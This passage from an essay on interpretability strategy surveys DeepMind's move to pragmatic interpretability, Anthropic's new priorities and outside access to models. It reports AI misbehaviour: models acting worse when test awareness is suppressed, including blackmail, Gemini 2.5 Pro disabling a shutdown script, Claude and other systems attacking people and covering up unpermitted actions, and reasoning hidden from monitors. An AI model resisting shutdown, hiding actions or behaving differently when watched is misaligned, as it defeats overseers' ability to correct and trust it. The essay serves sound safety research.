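$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)$$

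Here $\mathbf{h}_1$ and $\mathbf{h}_2$ are the activations on the two prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When steering partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this subtraction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that all the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. But steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify that suppressing awareness of the test caused a change in behaviour.

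DeepMind's team had also been disappointed by its progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team could tell little from better scores about what the features were good for. It learned far more from the practical tasks on which the features did badly.

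Nanda and colleagues see other obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Networks partly compensate when a researcher removes a component, so ablation can mislead researchers about what the component does. Modern models also reason at length and use tools, which makes their behaviour much harder to trace than a single prediction. The team also wants results within about ten years, and pays particular attention to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five.

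The new approach sets a demanding standard for automated explanations. If a feature affects the output and its examples suggest that it represents awareness of tests, Nanda and colleagues give that little weight. They consider it better evidence if steering with a vector made from prompts about tests changes how often a model uses blackmail.

Explanations also have to compete with methods that take much less work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Without needing to look at its activations, they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.

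### Explanations for people outside the field

In a research agenda published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, Fazl Barez also judges explanations by their usefulness, but to experts in other fields, such as a family doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis. The doctor asks why the model reached that diagnosis, and the system reports in medical terms which internal associations were responsible. Barez would judge the explanation by whether it helps the doctor notice a mistake and decide faster. An explanation that persuaded the doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis would count as a failure.

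The system would then correct the model. Suppose it reports that the model linked a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency because that is common at the patient's age, but the doctor knows that this doesn't hold for the patient's group. An interpretability agent would find the features or circuits responsible, compare several ways of editing them, permanently apply the edit with the fewest side effects, and check the result. Barez contrasts this with activation oracles and Transluce's decoders, which extract information without changing the model, though the system could use them as components.

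This is a plan, not a finished system, and one of its examples shows a weakness. A patient has a cough and is short of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The supposed error is that the model ignored jet lag, and the proposed fix is to steer it towards that diagnosis. But shortness of breath after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which neither diagnosis covers. Making such a correction permanent could make the model worse for later patients, so treating expert feedback as ground truth works only if someone also checks that feedback.

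### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic had been more optimistic about complete understanding. In 2025, Amodei compared the long-term goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that AI might become extremely powerful as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

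In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It was now concentrating on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training.

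Written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a problem for DeepMind's advice to start with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's reasoning. That was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but it won't be enough if a later model does the relevant thinking without writing it down.

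The other main reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Natural language autoencoders had already helped trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. They are well suited to investigating these incidents too, as long as investigators check their output by other means.

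These priorities don't necessarily conflict with Amodei's 2027 target, because it may be possible to detect most problems without explaining every part of a model. But they show that the team no longer relies on reaching a complete understanding in time.

### The case for long-term work

Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind argue that one additional researcher would probably achieve more by working on a measurable safety problem than on ambitious work. They don't think ambitious work should stop, however. They call it one bet among several and can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and investment.

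Amodei gives two reasons to want more than this. First, tests from outside are likely to miss deception in particular. He compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Second, developers currently discover jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, one at a time. If they understood the inside of the model well enough, they might be able to block all of them systematically.

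Cammarata argues that the original goal is also more achievable than it seemed, because AI agents can run experiments directly on a model's neurons and circuits at a scale that people can't match. Working directly on neurons would remove one of DeepMind's reasons for giving up, the persistent error in reconstructing activations, but it wouldn't make long chains of reasoning and tool use easier to follow.

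Some critics think that DeepMind's standard will discourage work that produces understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that methods that look inside a model require more resources than those that don't, yet have to beat them on the same task, so researchers will keep whichever methods perform best, whether or not they explain anything. *Balancing rigor and utility* objects that DeepMind gives no procedure for noticing when a proxy task stops measuring progress towards the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that could score perfectly by recognising statements like "I should lie now" but miss strategic deception. They recommend that researchers regularly look for such flaws but, according to the critique, don't specify when or how to do so, or who should be responsible.

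These objections are fair, but long-term research runs the same risk to a greater degree. A team without a task can work for years on a measure that means little, as DeepMind's team did with reconstruction error for much of 2024. The best argument for ambitious work is that proxy tasks mostly test for problems somebody has already thought of. Tests with planted objectives and known failures can't show whether a tool would find something unexpected. DeepMind's team partly agrees, since it still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody was looking for.

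### What outsiders can check

DeepMind's approach is harder for researchers outside large companies to follow. Its team is sceptical of research on toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models with artificially planted behaviour, because the results may not apply to the most capable systems. But these are the models that outsiders can most easily study. Nanda and colleagues attribute part of the Lindsey team's success to early access to new models and to private data such as training transcripts. DeepMind has similar advantages. Its researchers searched the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro and found signs of test awareness, along with odd expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Outsiders can read such examples but can't search the transcripts to see how common they are. They can still contribute simple methods, which need less computing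 power.

Much of the criticism that improved automated interpretability depended on published material. The Stanford audit and Chen's later reanalysis both relied on explanations that OpenAI had released. Dingeto could test a natural language autoencoder because Anthropic had released one for an open model. Nobody outside Anthropic could do the same for Claude Opus 4.6, because its activations are private.

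To trace a behaviour to its source, researchers need the training data as well as the weights. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes its models with the data and code used to train them. It describes how Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in one of these models to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the general improvements from training. Anyone can check this kind of result because the training data is public, unlike the data containing the faulty examples behind Claude's Russian replies.

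Commercial interests create further difficulties. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a "unique advantage" from interpretability, especially in industries where customers need explanations of decisions. He used this prospect to urge competitors to invest more. It may well have that effect, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their best methods to themselves. Goodfire sells access to tools based on the methods its papers promote, so independent replication is more important.

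Outside assessors can partly make up for the lack of public access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first groups to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Goodfire and Transluce have played a large part in automated interpretability, so they bring relevant skills. But Goodfire has taken money from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and has discussed selling itself to OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

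Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Employee-level access matters for interpretability because investigations often change direction. An assessor who finds a suspicious feature may next need the training data or an earlier version of the model, which an employee could simply go and look at.
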